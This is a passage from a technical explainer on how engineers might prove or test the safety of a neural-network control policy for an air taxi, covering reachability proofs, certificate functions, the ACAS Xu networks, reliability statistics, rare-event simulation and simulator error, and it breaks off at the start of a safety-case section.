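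For the air taxi, the initial states would be all positions and speeds at which an approach may begin. The disturbances would be all gusts up to a stated strength, and the unsafe states would be all those within 10 m of the building. A proof over 1,000 steps would establish that no approach within the operating domain comes within 10 m of the building. This claim covers every case rather than an average, so a single sequence of such gusts that pushed the aircraft within 10 m would disprove it, however improbable.

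The proof must cover the whole control loop, including both the policy's commands and the aircraft's responses. Much work on verifying neural networks covers only a single pass through the network, for example by proving that it will command a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) points out that this does not prove safety, because the result depends on how the aircraft responds and on what the network commands next. The air taxi's policy might always steer away from the building at 12 m, but the air taxi could still cross the line because it reached that point too fast.

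### Pushing sets of states through the loop

Reachability analysis follows all possible flights at once. In its simplest form, it stores a range for each state variable, which together make a box, and repeats these steps:

1. Calculate limits on the commands the network can give anywhere in the box.
2. Calculate limits on the next state, given those commands and the worst disturbances.
3. Draw a new box around all these next states.
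4. Stop if the new box overlaps the unsafe states. Otherwise, continue from the new box.

The first step is difficult because a network has many kinks and curves. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that encloses each kink or curve between two straight lines and combines the lines into limits on the output. In one of the paper's examples, the function max(0, 2x − 1) + 3 has the line x + 3 as an upper limit for x between 0 and 1. At x = 0.5, the limit is 3.5, but the true value is 3. Splitting the range at 0.5 removes the error because the function is a straight line on each half.

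The program uses the same idea on large problems. It first searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with one set of lines. Where the result is unclear, it cuts the box into smaller pieces, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of them at once. If time runs out, the program returns "unknown", which neither proves the policy safe nor suggests that it is unsafe.

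Repeating these steps makes the over-estimate grow. To see why, replace the air taxi's network with a simple rule that holds the aircraft 14.7 m from the building:

acceleration = −x − 2v

Here x is the deviation from 14.7 m, in metres, and v is the sideways speed in metres per second. At each decision, x changes by 0.1v and v changes by 0.1 times the acceleration. Suppose the aircraft starts at rest, up to 1 m from its planned distance, and there is no wind.

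| Time | True range of deviation | Range according to the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ±1 m | ±1 m |
| 1 s | ±0.74 m | ±1.29 m |
| 4.3 s | ±0.06 m | ±4.89 m |
| 10 s | ±0.0003 m | ±49 m |

The aircraft settles quickly, but after 4.3 seconds the box includes distances below 10 m and the proof fails. In reality, an aircraft that started too close to the building is now moving away from it. The box stores the ranges of distance and speed separately, so it also includes an aircraft that is too close and still getting closer. The next box is calculated from one that includes this impossible case, and the error soon grows by about 4 per cent per decision. Splitting the starting range into pieces helps little over a long flight, because covering all 1,000 decisions would take about 8 × 10¹⁶ pieces.

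Better methods preserve the link between distance and speed by using slanted shapes instead of boxes, or by calculating limits for several steps at once from the same starting set. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early tools for learned policies often produced large over-estimates because they analysed the network separately and passed its limits to another program.

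Engineers can also work backwards from the unsafe states and collect every state that could lead there. Akinwande and colleagues combined both directions. In a 50-step problem, for example, they followed the first 47 steps forwards and the last three backwards. The table compares this with a forward method from 2025, using each problem's smallest to largest version:

| System | State variables | Steps | Forward only (2025) | Both directions (2026), avoiding unsafe states |
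|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, a cart on a spring steadied by a rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 2–3 s | 6–9 s |
| Simplified car | 4 | 50 | 19–49 min | 4–7 min |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 10 | 97–120 min | 58–70 min |

The forward run also proves that the system reaches its goal. The combined method needs a separate run to prove this, which took up to three hours for the aircraft and made the whole proof slower than the forward method's.

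The air taxi is a much larger problem because it needs 1,000 steps, not 10 or 50, and more than six state variables. Akinwande and colleagues also assume that the network has no memory and receives the true state. A recurrent policy, like the one that landed the quadcopter on a moving deck, does have memory, and each number in that memory would be another state variable. The range sensor's error would also have to be included among the disturbances.

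When a multi-step analysis fails to prove that a controller is safe, the method in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) turns the failed analysis into instructions for correcting the controller. The method uses controllers that are exactly equivalent to a logic circuit, so engineers can patch the faulty part locally instead of retraining.

### Certificates that need only one step

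Certificate functions avoid the growing error because engineers have to check only one step. In the simple example, take the three numbers x, x + v and x + 2v. Their values at the next decision are:

- next x = 0.9x + 0.1(x + v)
- next (x + v) = 0.9(x + v)
- next (x + 2v) = 0.9(x + 2v) − 0.1(x + v)

If all three numbers are between −1 and 1 at one decision, they will also be between −1 and 1 at the next, and therefore at every later one. An aircraft that starts at rest within 1 m of its planned distance meets this condition, so it never deviates by more than 1 m. The third number is the commanded acceleration with its sign reversed, so the command also stays within the 1 m/s² that the motors can deliver. This could not be proved with the boxes, even for five seconds.

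A barrier certificate proves that the system never leaves a safe region. It resembles the barrier function in a safety filter, but it applies to the policy's own commands, with no filter correcting them. A Lyapunov function is a stronger certificate. It is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else, and its value shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at each step, so the system must also settle at that state.

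Engineers can rarely find such a function by hand for a neural policy, so they train a second network to be the certificate. They train it until the conditions hold at many sample points, then use a verifier to check the whole region. If the verifier finds a state where the conditions fail, they add that state to the training data and repeat the process. Li and colleagues included the verifier's limits in training, which made the final check five times faster for a simulated quadrotor moving in two dimensions than training on counterexamples alone did.

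A certificate may be valid near the planned path but fail in distant corners of the box, where the aircraft never goes. Li and colleagues therefore require the function to decrease only where its value is below a chosen level. They also check that one step from any state in that region never leaves the box.

Constrained reinforcement learning can help find certificates. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, added a certificate to the Lagrangian method and trained it together with the policy. They report policies with no violations on several tests, along with a numerical check of the certificate. They also prove that training converges to a valid certificate, but a real training run stops after a finite time, so its result still needs a complete check.

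### Bounding the probability of failure

Engineers can use a supermartingale certificate to bound the probability of failure, rather than assume a maximum gust strength and prove safety for every gust up to it. The certificate is a function V that is never negative and does not increase on average from one step to the next, although it may rise during a particular flight.

Suppose that each second a gust pushes the air taxi 1 m closer to the building with probability 0.1, and otherwise the policy moves it 1 m further away. It starts at 14 m and is clear once it reaches 20 m. The first unsafe position is 9 m. Let

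V = 8^(14 − distance)

V is 1 at the start and 8⁵ = 32,768 at 9 m. Each move away divides V by 8 and each move closer multiplies it by 8, so after one second its average is

0.9 × V/8 + 0.1 × 8V = 0.9125V

V therefore falls on average. We stop the calculation as soon as an aircraft reaches 9 m. If more than one approach in 32,768 reached 9 m, those approaches alone would give V an average above 1. But V starts at 1 and cannot rise on average, so the probability of reaching 9 m is at most 1 in 32,768. The true probability is about 1 in 59,000.

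*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version of the certificate that also proves the system reaches its target. V must fall on average by at least a fixed amount at each step until the system reaches the target. If V is at most 1 in every starting state and at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state, the system reaches its target safely with probability at least p. This guarantee has no time limit, whereas older methods divide the states into a finite number of cells and accumulate errors over time, so longer runs need more cells. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a similar certificate for systems that move continuously under random disturbances.

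Very small probabilities make these functions hard to learn. For the catastrophic allowance of one crossing in three billion approaches, V would have to rise from 1 at 14.7 m to three billion at 10 m, about 640 million per metre. A verifier that checks V at grid points has to allow for how much V can change between them, so a steep function needs an extremely fine grid. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train the network to output the logarithm of V instead, which rises only from 0 to 21.8 over the same distance, about 4.6 per metre.

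They proved a success probability of 99.9999 per cent for four problems with two state variables, in about 40 to 175 seconds each. One problem with three variables took about eight minutes to reach the same probability, and another reached only 99.99 per cent. With four variables, five of ten attempts reached 99.99 per cent within 90 minutes. The loop adjusts the policy as well as the certificate, so engineers would have to remeasure the policy's reward afterwards.

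A failure probability of one in a million would meet the air taxi's limit for a major failure condition, but it is 30 times the limit for a hazardous one and 3,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one. Like the probabilistic shield, the certificate needs exact disturbance probabilities, and no wind record can provide them for gusts as rare as one in three billion.

Certificates could become easier to find, because reinforcement learning already computes something very similar. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves this for policies that meet their specification with probability one, under some further conditions. If the reward is 1 in the states that the system should reach and 0 elsewhere, the value, which is the expected future reward, rises on average as the policy gets closer to those states. The largest possible value minus the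 current one then falls on average, as a certificate requires. Abate and colleagues confirmed the result on a small grid where they could calculate the values exactly. For an aircraft, a network would only approximate the values, and a verifier would still have to check them.

### Reading a margin from a proof

A proof about reachable states gives a margin in metres, the distance from the limit to the closest reachable state. In the windless example, the air taxi never comes closer than 13.7 m, so its margin is 3.7 m. If the proof over-estimates the set of reachable states, the true margin is at least as large as the calculated one.

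Engineers can also raise the allowed disturbance until the proof fails, and use the largest value that passes as the margin. Suppose the air taxi starts at rest within 0.5 m of its planned distance, and gusts can accelerate it by up to 0.25 m/s² in either direction at any time. The three numbers then stay within 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the aircraft keeps at least 14.2 m from the building. With stronger gusts, this proof fails because it can no longer guarantee that the command stays within the 1 m/s² the motors can deliver. The aircraft would still be more than 4 m from the distance limit, and a better certificate might prove a larger margin.

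Li and colleagues give a general form of this test for neural certificates. Suppose the function V shrinks by a fraction κ at each step, apart from an increase of at most ν caused by the disturbance. A system that starts where V is at most ρ then stays there if

ν ≤ κρ

With κ = 0.05 and ρ = 2, for instance, the disturbance may add up to 0.1 per step.

The same method could provide a substitute for the gain margin, which a nonlinear policy lacks. Engineers would prove that the policy is safe for every motor response between half and twice the expected strength (±6 dB). Unlike an analysis at chosen operating points, this proof would also cover large deviations from those points.

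### ACAS X, an optimised table

The best-known attempt to prove the safety of an optimised controller in aviation concerns the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which the FAA developed. The version for large aircraft tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, commands turns.

Its designers computed the advice before flight by dynamic programming on a Markov decision process. The program worked backwards from a possible collision to find the advice with the lowest expected future penalty in each state. A single weighted penalty covered both collisions and nuisances such as unnecessary alerts, so this is the fixed-penalty approach, not a constrained process with a budget. The program used a known model of how aircraft move instead of learning by trial and error.

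In flight, the system has only approximate estimates of the other aircraft's position and speed. It represents them as a set of weighted samples, looks up the cost of each possible advisory for every sample, and chooses the advisory with the lowest weighted average cost. This handles sensor noise, but because it averages the danger across the samples, it relies on the samples and their weights being correct.

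The designers simulated about 1.5 million encounters drawn from a statistical model of air traffic and compared the number of near-collisions with and without the system. RTCA and EUROCAE, which write American and European avionics standards, published standards for the large-aircraft version in 2018 and for ACAS Xu in 2020.

Proving anything about the table directly is impractical. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), its core has 29,212,664 regions in five dimensions, which give at least half a trillion cases. Researchers therefore derived formulas for the regions in which each advisory is safe. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates their theorem that the aircraft do not collide if the first advisory is safe where it is given and the system changes it only to another that is safe in the new state. The theorem depends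 on assumptions about, for example, how quickly the pilot reacts.

The researchers then compared the table with the formulas and in 2015 found states in which a development version gave advice that conflicted with the theorem. The first proofs assumed that the other aircraft flies straight. The 2021 work treats the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft can manoeuvre.

### What happened when networks replaced the table

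The ACAS Xu lookup table is too large to store easily on certified aircraft computers. Researchers compressed the table from an early prototype about a thousandfold into 45 neural networks, which became a standard test for verification tools. Most of the resulting proofs covered single passes through a network. Bak and Tran tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions in the closed loop, where each output affects the next input.

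They rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the network, which left only finitely many possible inputs. They then worked backwards from every near-collision, defined as a horizontal distance below 152 m with no vertical separation. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the system.

| Own speed | Other aircraft's speed | Result |
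|---|---|---|
| 30–366 m/s | 0–366 m/s | Near-collisions found, usually within a minute |
| 290–305 m/s | 0–366 m/s | Near-collision found at an own speed of 294 m/s |
| 305–366 m/s | 0–366 m/s | Rounded version proved safe in 32 minutes |
| 61 m/s | 56 m/s | Rounded version proved safe in 61 seconds |

The near-collisions still occurred when Bak and Tran replayed them with the original networks, without rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of the other's path when the network turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment the measured angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, although the real direction had hardly changed.

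The successful proofs are narrow. One requires the aircraft to fly close to the speed of sound or faster, and the other covers a single pair of speeds. Both apply only to the rounded version and check for a near-collision once a second. Two fast aircraft flying head-on can cross the whole danger zone in less than half a second, so a near-collision can happen between checks. Either proof would usually catch a similar flight with slightly different timing, but a complete proof would have to cover the time between checks.

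Random simulation found some of the same problems but missed the most extreme ones. On average, 1.5 million runs produced 17 near-collisions when the aircraft were at the same altitude and 0.07 when they were climbing or descending relative to each other. In 150 million runs of the second kind, the own aircraft flew no faster than 105 m/s in any near-collision, whereas working backwards had found a near-collision in which it flew at 294 m/s.

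Two remedies keep the networks small. Bak and Tran suggest leaving the rounding in the finished system, which then behaves like a large table that engineers can check entry by entry, whatever the network's design. The rounding may reduce performance slightly. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the Safety Net, a hybrid design that reduces memory use while keeping the compressed data correct.

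ACAS X is only a partial precedent for the air taxi. It shows that aviation can standardise control logic that a computer optimised and no engineer wrote line by line. But engineers can compare every output of its networks with the original table, and no such table of correct commands exists for a policy learned by trial. ACAS X also acts only after other means of keeping aircraft apart have failed, so its designers could justify it by a reduction in collisions. The air taxi's policy would steer every approach, so it would have to meet the full allowance itself.

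### The model and the aircraft

All these proofs concern the simulator's equations, which may not fully describe the real aircraft. The equations may omit a wind vortex behind a building, wear in a motor or a flexible mounting. Some verification programs also neglect rounding errors in the arithmetic of the computer that runs the policy, so a proof may not cover the policy as it runs on that computer.

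A proof can allow for differences between the model and the real aircraft by including a bounded disturbance. If the aircraft's motion never differs from the model's by more than that bound, the proof applies to the aircraft as well. Engineers can test this in flight by comparing each measured movement with the model's prediction. A larger bound covers larger differences but makes the proof harder, and it does not help if the sensors used for the comparison are wrong.

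Another response is to keep comparing the model with the real system while it is in service. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) explains how guarantees proved for a model can carry over to the running system. A monitor checks whether the latest movement fits the model and switches to a backup if it does not. The air taxi's backup would have to be safe in the conditions that the model failed to describe, and the monitor can react only after the first unexpected movement.

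Bak and Tran add that a system should at least be safe under ideal assumptions. If a near-collision occurs even when sensors and turns are assumed to be perfect, that is strong evidence of a fault, although proving the system safe under those assumptions would be only weak evidence of safety. Formal analysis can be worth the effort before any model is good enough for certification, because it finds faults that engineers can correct.

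A proof also replaces one claim that engineers cannot test with several limits that they can check by measurement, such as the strongest gust, the largest sensor error and the longest delay. But the proof applies only while all these limits hold at the same time, so engineers would have to show that any of them is exceeded no more often than the allowed rate of catastrophic failure.

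## How much testing can show

Engineers can use tests to check the assumptions of a proof, or they can skip the proof and count how often the whole aircraft gets closer than 10 m. Either way, they need to know how small a failure probability a given number of failure-free trials can support.

### The rule of three

Suppose the frozen policy comes inside 10 m on a fraction p of approaches, and the approaches are independent. The probability that n approaches in a row all stay outside is

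(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

At the customary 95 per cent confidence, engineers reject every p that would give such a clean run a probability below 5 per cent. Since e^(−np) is 0.05 when np = ln 20, or about 3, a clean run of n approaches supports

p ≤ 3/n

| Approaches without a crossing | Crossing probability supported | Flying time for one air taxi |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 per cent | 33 hours |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 139 days |
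| 900,000 | 1 in 300,000 (allowance for a major failure condition) | 34 years |
| 90 million | 1 in 30 million (hazardous) | 3,400 years |
| 9 billion | 1 in three billion (catastrophic) | 342,000 years |

Tetteh and Fleming tested each of their policies for 100 episodes, so even a perfect record would have supported only the first row. A fleet of 100 air taxis flying eight hours a day could complete enough approaches for the third row in about a year. No fleet could complete enough for the last row, which requires nine billion approaches, or about 14 billion if there is a single crossing during the test.

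*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95 per cent confidence means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. It does not mean that the system has a 95 per cent probability of meeting the limit.

The test would also fail many policies that meet the limit. A policy whose true crossing rate is exactly at the limit of one in three billion would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing nine billion approaches without a crossing. For a 95 per cent chance of passing, the manufacturer would need a large probability margin, with a true crossing rate about 58 times lower than the limit.

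### The arguments of 1993

Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing cannot establish such low failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for more than a million years before failing, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years to produce the first failure.

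They then examined two ways around the problem. Developers can correct each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, each correction cut the failure probability to roughly a quarter of its previous value, on average. At that rate the developers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

The alternative is redundancy, for instance three separately written programs that vote. If each fails once in a million executions and runs once a second, the voting system's probability of failure is about 10⁻⁸ per hour if the failures are independent, but could be as high as 10⁻² if they are not. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Even a much longer test could not establish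 independence. If two programs failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failures.

Testing the air taxi presents the same difficulty. In the earlier calculation, the policy erred once in 10,000 approaches and the safety filter missed one in 300,000 of those errors. By the rule of three, confirming the filter's rate takes 900,000 policy errors without a miss, which would require about nine billion approaches. Engineers could provoke errors deliberately, but they would then have to show that the filter catches natural errors at least as reliably as provoked ones.

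*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which update an observer's prior belief with test results. For an observer with no prior opinion, the probability that a system survives another s hours after t hours without failure is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is therefore only 50%.

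Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether a development method's past record could support a reliability claim. If the method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, an observer without a prior opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92 per cent after ten projects. That figure assumes that the projects are similar, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. Combining such a record with failure-free tests helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. Littlewood and Strigini therefore advised designing the rest of the system so that the software does not need such extreme reliability. They mention British nuclear guidelines that did not allow anyone to assume a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety software.

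Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, corrected the common misreading that their earlier argument had proposed one numerical limit for all systems. By then, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the program that judges each result could be trusted.

### Evidence from before the test

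Zhao and colleagues developed a way to count earlier evidence without exaggerating it, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor does not have to supply a complete prior distribution, only a limited statement such as "I am 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is at most ε". The method considers every distribution that fits the statement and uses the least favourable one. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below a limit p (larger than ε) is then about

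θe^(−εn) / [ θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn) ]

where θ is the prior confidence, here 0.9.

Zhao and colleagues used this to calculate how many miles self-driving cars must drive without a death to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The classical calculation gives 275 million. The figure falls to 69 million with 90 per cent prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than humans, but rises to 476 million with only 10 per cent.

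For the air taxi, 90 per cent prior confidence in a crossing rate 100 times below the catastrophic allowance reduces the number of approaches needed from nine billion to 2.3 billion. If the manufacturer can fly only a million approaches, prior confidence must be 94.998 per cent for the test to raise it to 95. The flights would add almost nothing to that confidence, a point Littlewood and Strigini made in 1993.

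Such strong prior confidence could come from the way the software was developed. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) treats development assurance as evidence that a program contains no faults, and combines this with evidence of failure-free operation. A neural network flying in random gusts is unlikely to be free of faults, but a filter of a few lines might be. Suppose a flawed filter misses every error, and the policy errs once in 10,000 approaches. The pair then meets the catastrophic allowance if the assessor gives the filter at most a one in 300,000 chance of being flawed. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a development method would need a record of about 300,000 successful projects to justify that level of confidence.

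Evidence also loses value when conditions change. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and then moves to another. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the second city is no more dangerous for it, the car needs another 19 million clean miles there, or 170 million if the assessor is only 80 per cent sure. The same calculation applies to a new software version, so a manufacturer that retrains the air taxi's network cannot carry over its flight record in full.

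Shared weather can also make the approaches in a test dependent on each other. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that a long run of successes can eventually reduce the conservative confidence of assessors who doubt that their tests are independent.

Incomplete records can lead to dangerously optimistic safety claims even when assessors try to use them conservatively. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found this with logs that show that a classifier failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They also note that when a safety monitor intervenes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Engineers who count the air taxi's filter interventions would have to reconstruct the missing outcomes by simulation.

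### Faster ways to find rare failures

Nine billion approaches are more feasible in a simulator than in the air. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) ran a driverless truck's software through 2,000 random simulations in about 26 hours. At that speed and the cloud price they quote, nine billion runs would take 13,500 machine-years and cost about $140 million. Many machines could share the work, but better sampling can reduce it far more.

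*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Certification requires the last of these. In the gust model from the supermartingale example, the air taxi moves 1 m each second, towards the building in a gust (probability 0.1) and away from it otherwise. About one run in 59,000 that starts 14 m from the building reaches the unsafe distance of 9 m before getting clear at 20 m. Ordinary simulation therefore needs about 1.5 million runs to estimate this probability with a relative standard error of 20 per cent.

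**Importance sampling** makes failures common in the simulation and corrects for the change afterwards. Raising the probability of a gust from 0.1 to 0.9 makes nearly every run reach 9 m. To correct for this, the program divides a run's weight by nine for each gust, which was nine times too likely, and multiplies it by nine for each move away, which was nine times too rare. A run that gets from 14 m to 9 m contains five more gusts than moves away, so its weight is 1/9⁵, or 1/59,049. The estimated probability is the average weight over all runs, counting safe runs as zero. Here, a handful of runs gives an almost exact estimate.

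Real problems rarely allow such a perfect choice. Suppose the simulator also includes a false sensor reading that steers the aircraft into the building at the very start of one approach in 10,000. The true probability is then about one in 8,600. If the engineers increase only the gusts, there is a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 runs will contain no false reading. The estimate will then stay at one in 59,000, with hardly any scatter to indicate the error. If one run contains a false reading, it has a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to about one in 1,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this problem, called under-coverage, in estimating how often language models produce rare harmful outputs.

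Importance sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the probability of failure, but the estimate is reliable only if the altered simulation covers all the important ways to fail. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes using it to estimate the probability of near-collisions and notes that a good sampling distribution is hard to choose. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* recommends searching for the failure region first, then concentrating tests there and calculating a certified probability.

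**Splitting**, also called subset simulation, divides the way to a failure into stages. To reach 9 m, the air taxi must first reach 13, 12, 11 and 10 m. The program starts 1,000 runs at 14 m, restarts another 1,000 from 13 m, and so on down to 10 m. In each stage, about one run in nine gets a metre closer before the air taxi is clear. Multiplying the five measured fractions gives the probability of reaching 9 m, about 1/9⁵. These 5,000 runs estimate it as precisely as the 1.5 million ordinary ones. With ten such stages, 10,000 runs could estimate a probability of one in 3.5 billion.

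This method works when danger builds up gradually and engineers can measure its progress. If a false reading caused a crossing without the system passing through the stages, the estimate would miss it. The industry practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use similar techniques, but they named the large number of variables in realistic scenarios as a key limitation.

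**Adaptive stress testing** trains a second reinforcement learning agent to make the system fail. The agent chooses the disturbances, earns more reward for likely ones, and is penalized if the run ends without a failure. In the gust model, it would learn to send five gusts in a row. That sequence has a probability of one in 100,000, but the total probability of failure is one in 59,000 because longer sequences with some moves away also reach 9 m. The method finds a likely failure, but the number of failures found during the search doesn't measure how often they occur naturally.

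In simulations by Warner and colleagues, a vehicle cut in front of a truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of its position. No collisions occurred in 2,000 random runs, which supports a collision probability of at most 0.15 per cent for that scenario, but a trained stress tester caused collisions in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs. Its failures tended to follow one pattern. A slower method based on a diffusion model found failures that were more varied and more likely to occur, with nine collisions in 300 runs. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. The other five exposed faults in the planner, which engineers can correct.

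### A gate for trained policies

In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) combine a search for failures with a statistical guarantee. Their method examines a finished policy, then deploys it, refuses it or abstains. If it abstains, a conventional controller runs the plant. They tested the method on a simulated paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant.

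The operator first fixes a "deployment contract", which includes a distribution of stress conditions such as sensor noise, delay and drift. In the tests, 70 per cent of the scenarios were normal and 30 per cent stressful. Each scenario gets a score that combines the violation rate, the tail cost and the recovery time, and a score below 0.8 counts as a failure. A scenario with some violations can therefore still pass. A policy is unsafe if it fails in more than 5 per cent of the scenarios. The method then works as follows:

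1. It simulates the policy under selected conditions and fits a statistical model of the score. Each new simulation goes where the score is probably near 0.8, the model is uncertain and the contract makes the conditions likely.
2. A neural network, trained on 200 other policies, converts a summary of this search into a predicted risk between 0 and 1.
3. The program makes the same prediction for 500 further policies and tests each of them on fresh scenarios from the contract. A safe policy gets an error of 0. An unsafe one gets 1 minus its predicted risk, so the error is large if the network thought it safe. The 451st smallest of the 500 errors becomes the safety margin.
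4. The method deploys the new policy if its predicted risk plus the margin is at most 0.05, refuses it if the prediction alone exceeds 0.05, and otherwise abstains.

Step 3 is a form of conformal calibration, which derives a guarantee from ranks alone. If the new policy comes from the same source as the 500, its error is equally likely to take any of the 501 ranks, so it has at most a 10 per cent chance of exceeding the margin. Any unsafe policy that passes the gate has an error above the margin, because its predicted risk was at most 0.05. The probability that the new policy is both unsafe and deployed is therefore at most 10 per cent.

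| Gate | Unsafe share of deployed policies | Policies with a definite decision (coverage) | Unsafe share at 85 per cent coverage | Simulations per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% | 4.8% | 152 |
| Ensemble of networks | 8.6% | 79.8% | 8.2% | 320 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 9.2% | 81.4% | 8.8% | 280 |
| Search for the failure boundary alone | Not given | Not given | 7.2% | 185 |

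In the main comparison, the gate had about half as many unsafe deployments as the best alternative, although the difference is smaller at equal coverage. The option to abstain mattered most. Without it, the unsafe share rose from 4.4 to 16.4 per cent. The 4.4 per cent was measured, while the theorem guarantees only that the share is at most 10 per cent.

The guarantee also holds only on average over policies, but a manufacturer wants to certify a single policy. If fewer than a tenth of the policies from a source are unsafe, the guarantee holds even for a gate that approves all of them. The guarantee fails if the manufacturer trains many policies and submits the best, because that policy does not come from the same distribution as the other 500. Training 500 comparable policies is less of an obstacle. It would take one desktop computer about two months at three hours per policy, the time Shankar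 and colleagues needed for their main training.

The permitted failure probability of 0.05 is 15,000 times the air taxi's allowance for a major failure condition and 150 million times its allowance for a catastrophic one. Engineers could set a lower limit, but step 3 would then need more scenarios to tell safe policies from unsafe ones. At the catastrophic allowance, each of the 500 policies would need about nine billion failure-free simulations. Jang and colleagues write that their method should not replace certification in fields such as aviation.

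### The error of the simulator

A simulated estimate needs another term before it applies to the real aircraft:

real crossing probability ≤ simulated estimate + sampling error + simulator error

More runs reduce only the sampling error. To bound the simulator error, let η be the largest difference, at any one decision, between the probabilities that the simulator and reality give to any set of next states. Over an approach of 1,000 decisions, the simulated and real crossing probabilities can then differ by at most 1,000η. Keeping this difference below the catastrophic allowance requires η to be below 3.3 × 10⁻¹³. An effect missing from the simulator could make η that large if it occurred once in three trillion decisions. To rule out such an effect by observation, engineers would have to watch nine trillion real decisions, or nine billion approaches.

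The bound is pessimistic because many differences do not move the aircraft towards the building. But small errors in the model can greatly change the probability of rare events. If gusts in the earlier example occur with probability 0.12 instead of 0.1, the crossing probability rises from one in 59,000 to one in 21,000. The same error makes a failure that takes ten such stages almost eight times as likely.

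Flight tests can correct a simulator, but they don't provide a bound this small. Katz and colleagues report that the team developing ACAS X for large aircraft flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to update and validate its simulation tools. They add that such flights are not intended to show that a system meets rigorous safety requirements. Jang and colleagues measured how many deployed policies were unsafe when conditions departed from the contract. A 10 per cent shift raised the unsafe share from 4.4 to 7.2 per cent, and a 30 per cent shift raised it to 19.4 per cent. Regular recalibration reduced the share under the 30 per cent shift to 9.2 per cent. They also recommend running a new policy in "shadow mode", where it computes commands that the plant does not carry out.

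The two-city theorem of Zhao and colleagues can account for doubt about the simulator if we treat the simulator as the first city and reality as the second. Before testing, engineers might be 90 per cent confident that the policy's simulated crossing rate is 100 times below the catastrophic allowance, and 80 per cent confident that the real rate is no worse than the simulated one. Their confidence in the real aircraft would then stay below 78 per cent, however many simulated approaches succeeded. To raise it to 95 per cent, they would need more than five billion real approaches or, without any real flights, more than 95.5 per cent confidence in the simulator. They can increase their confidence in the simulator by simulating stronger gusts and noisier sensors than the aircraft will encounter, but the policy then has to meet the allowance under those harsher conditions.

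## The safety case and the rules regulators are writing

An applicant seeking to certify the air taxi would have several kinds of evidence: a proof that holds up to a certain gust strength, a filter whose code people can review, a record of simulated and real approaches, and measurements of the sensor's error. None of these alone shows that the air taxi stays within the catastrophic allowance of one crossing in three billion approaches. A safety case combines them into one argument, so that an assessor can see which claim each piece supports and what would fail if that piece were wrong.

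### From one claim to many pieces of evidence

The argument starts with a claim about the whole aircraft in its operating domain. Engineers divide this claim into narrower ones until a test, an analysis or a measurement can settle each of them. They often draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. For the air taxi, the main claim is that at most one approach in three billion comes inside 10 m. The narrower claims might be:

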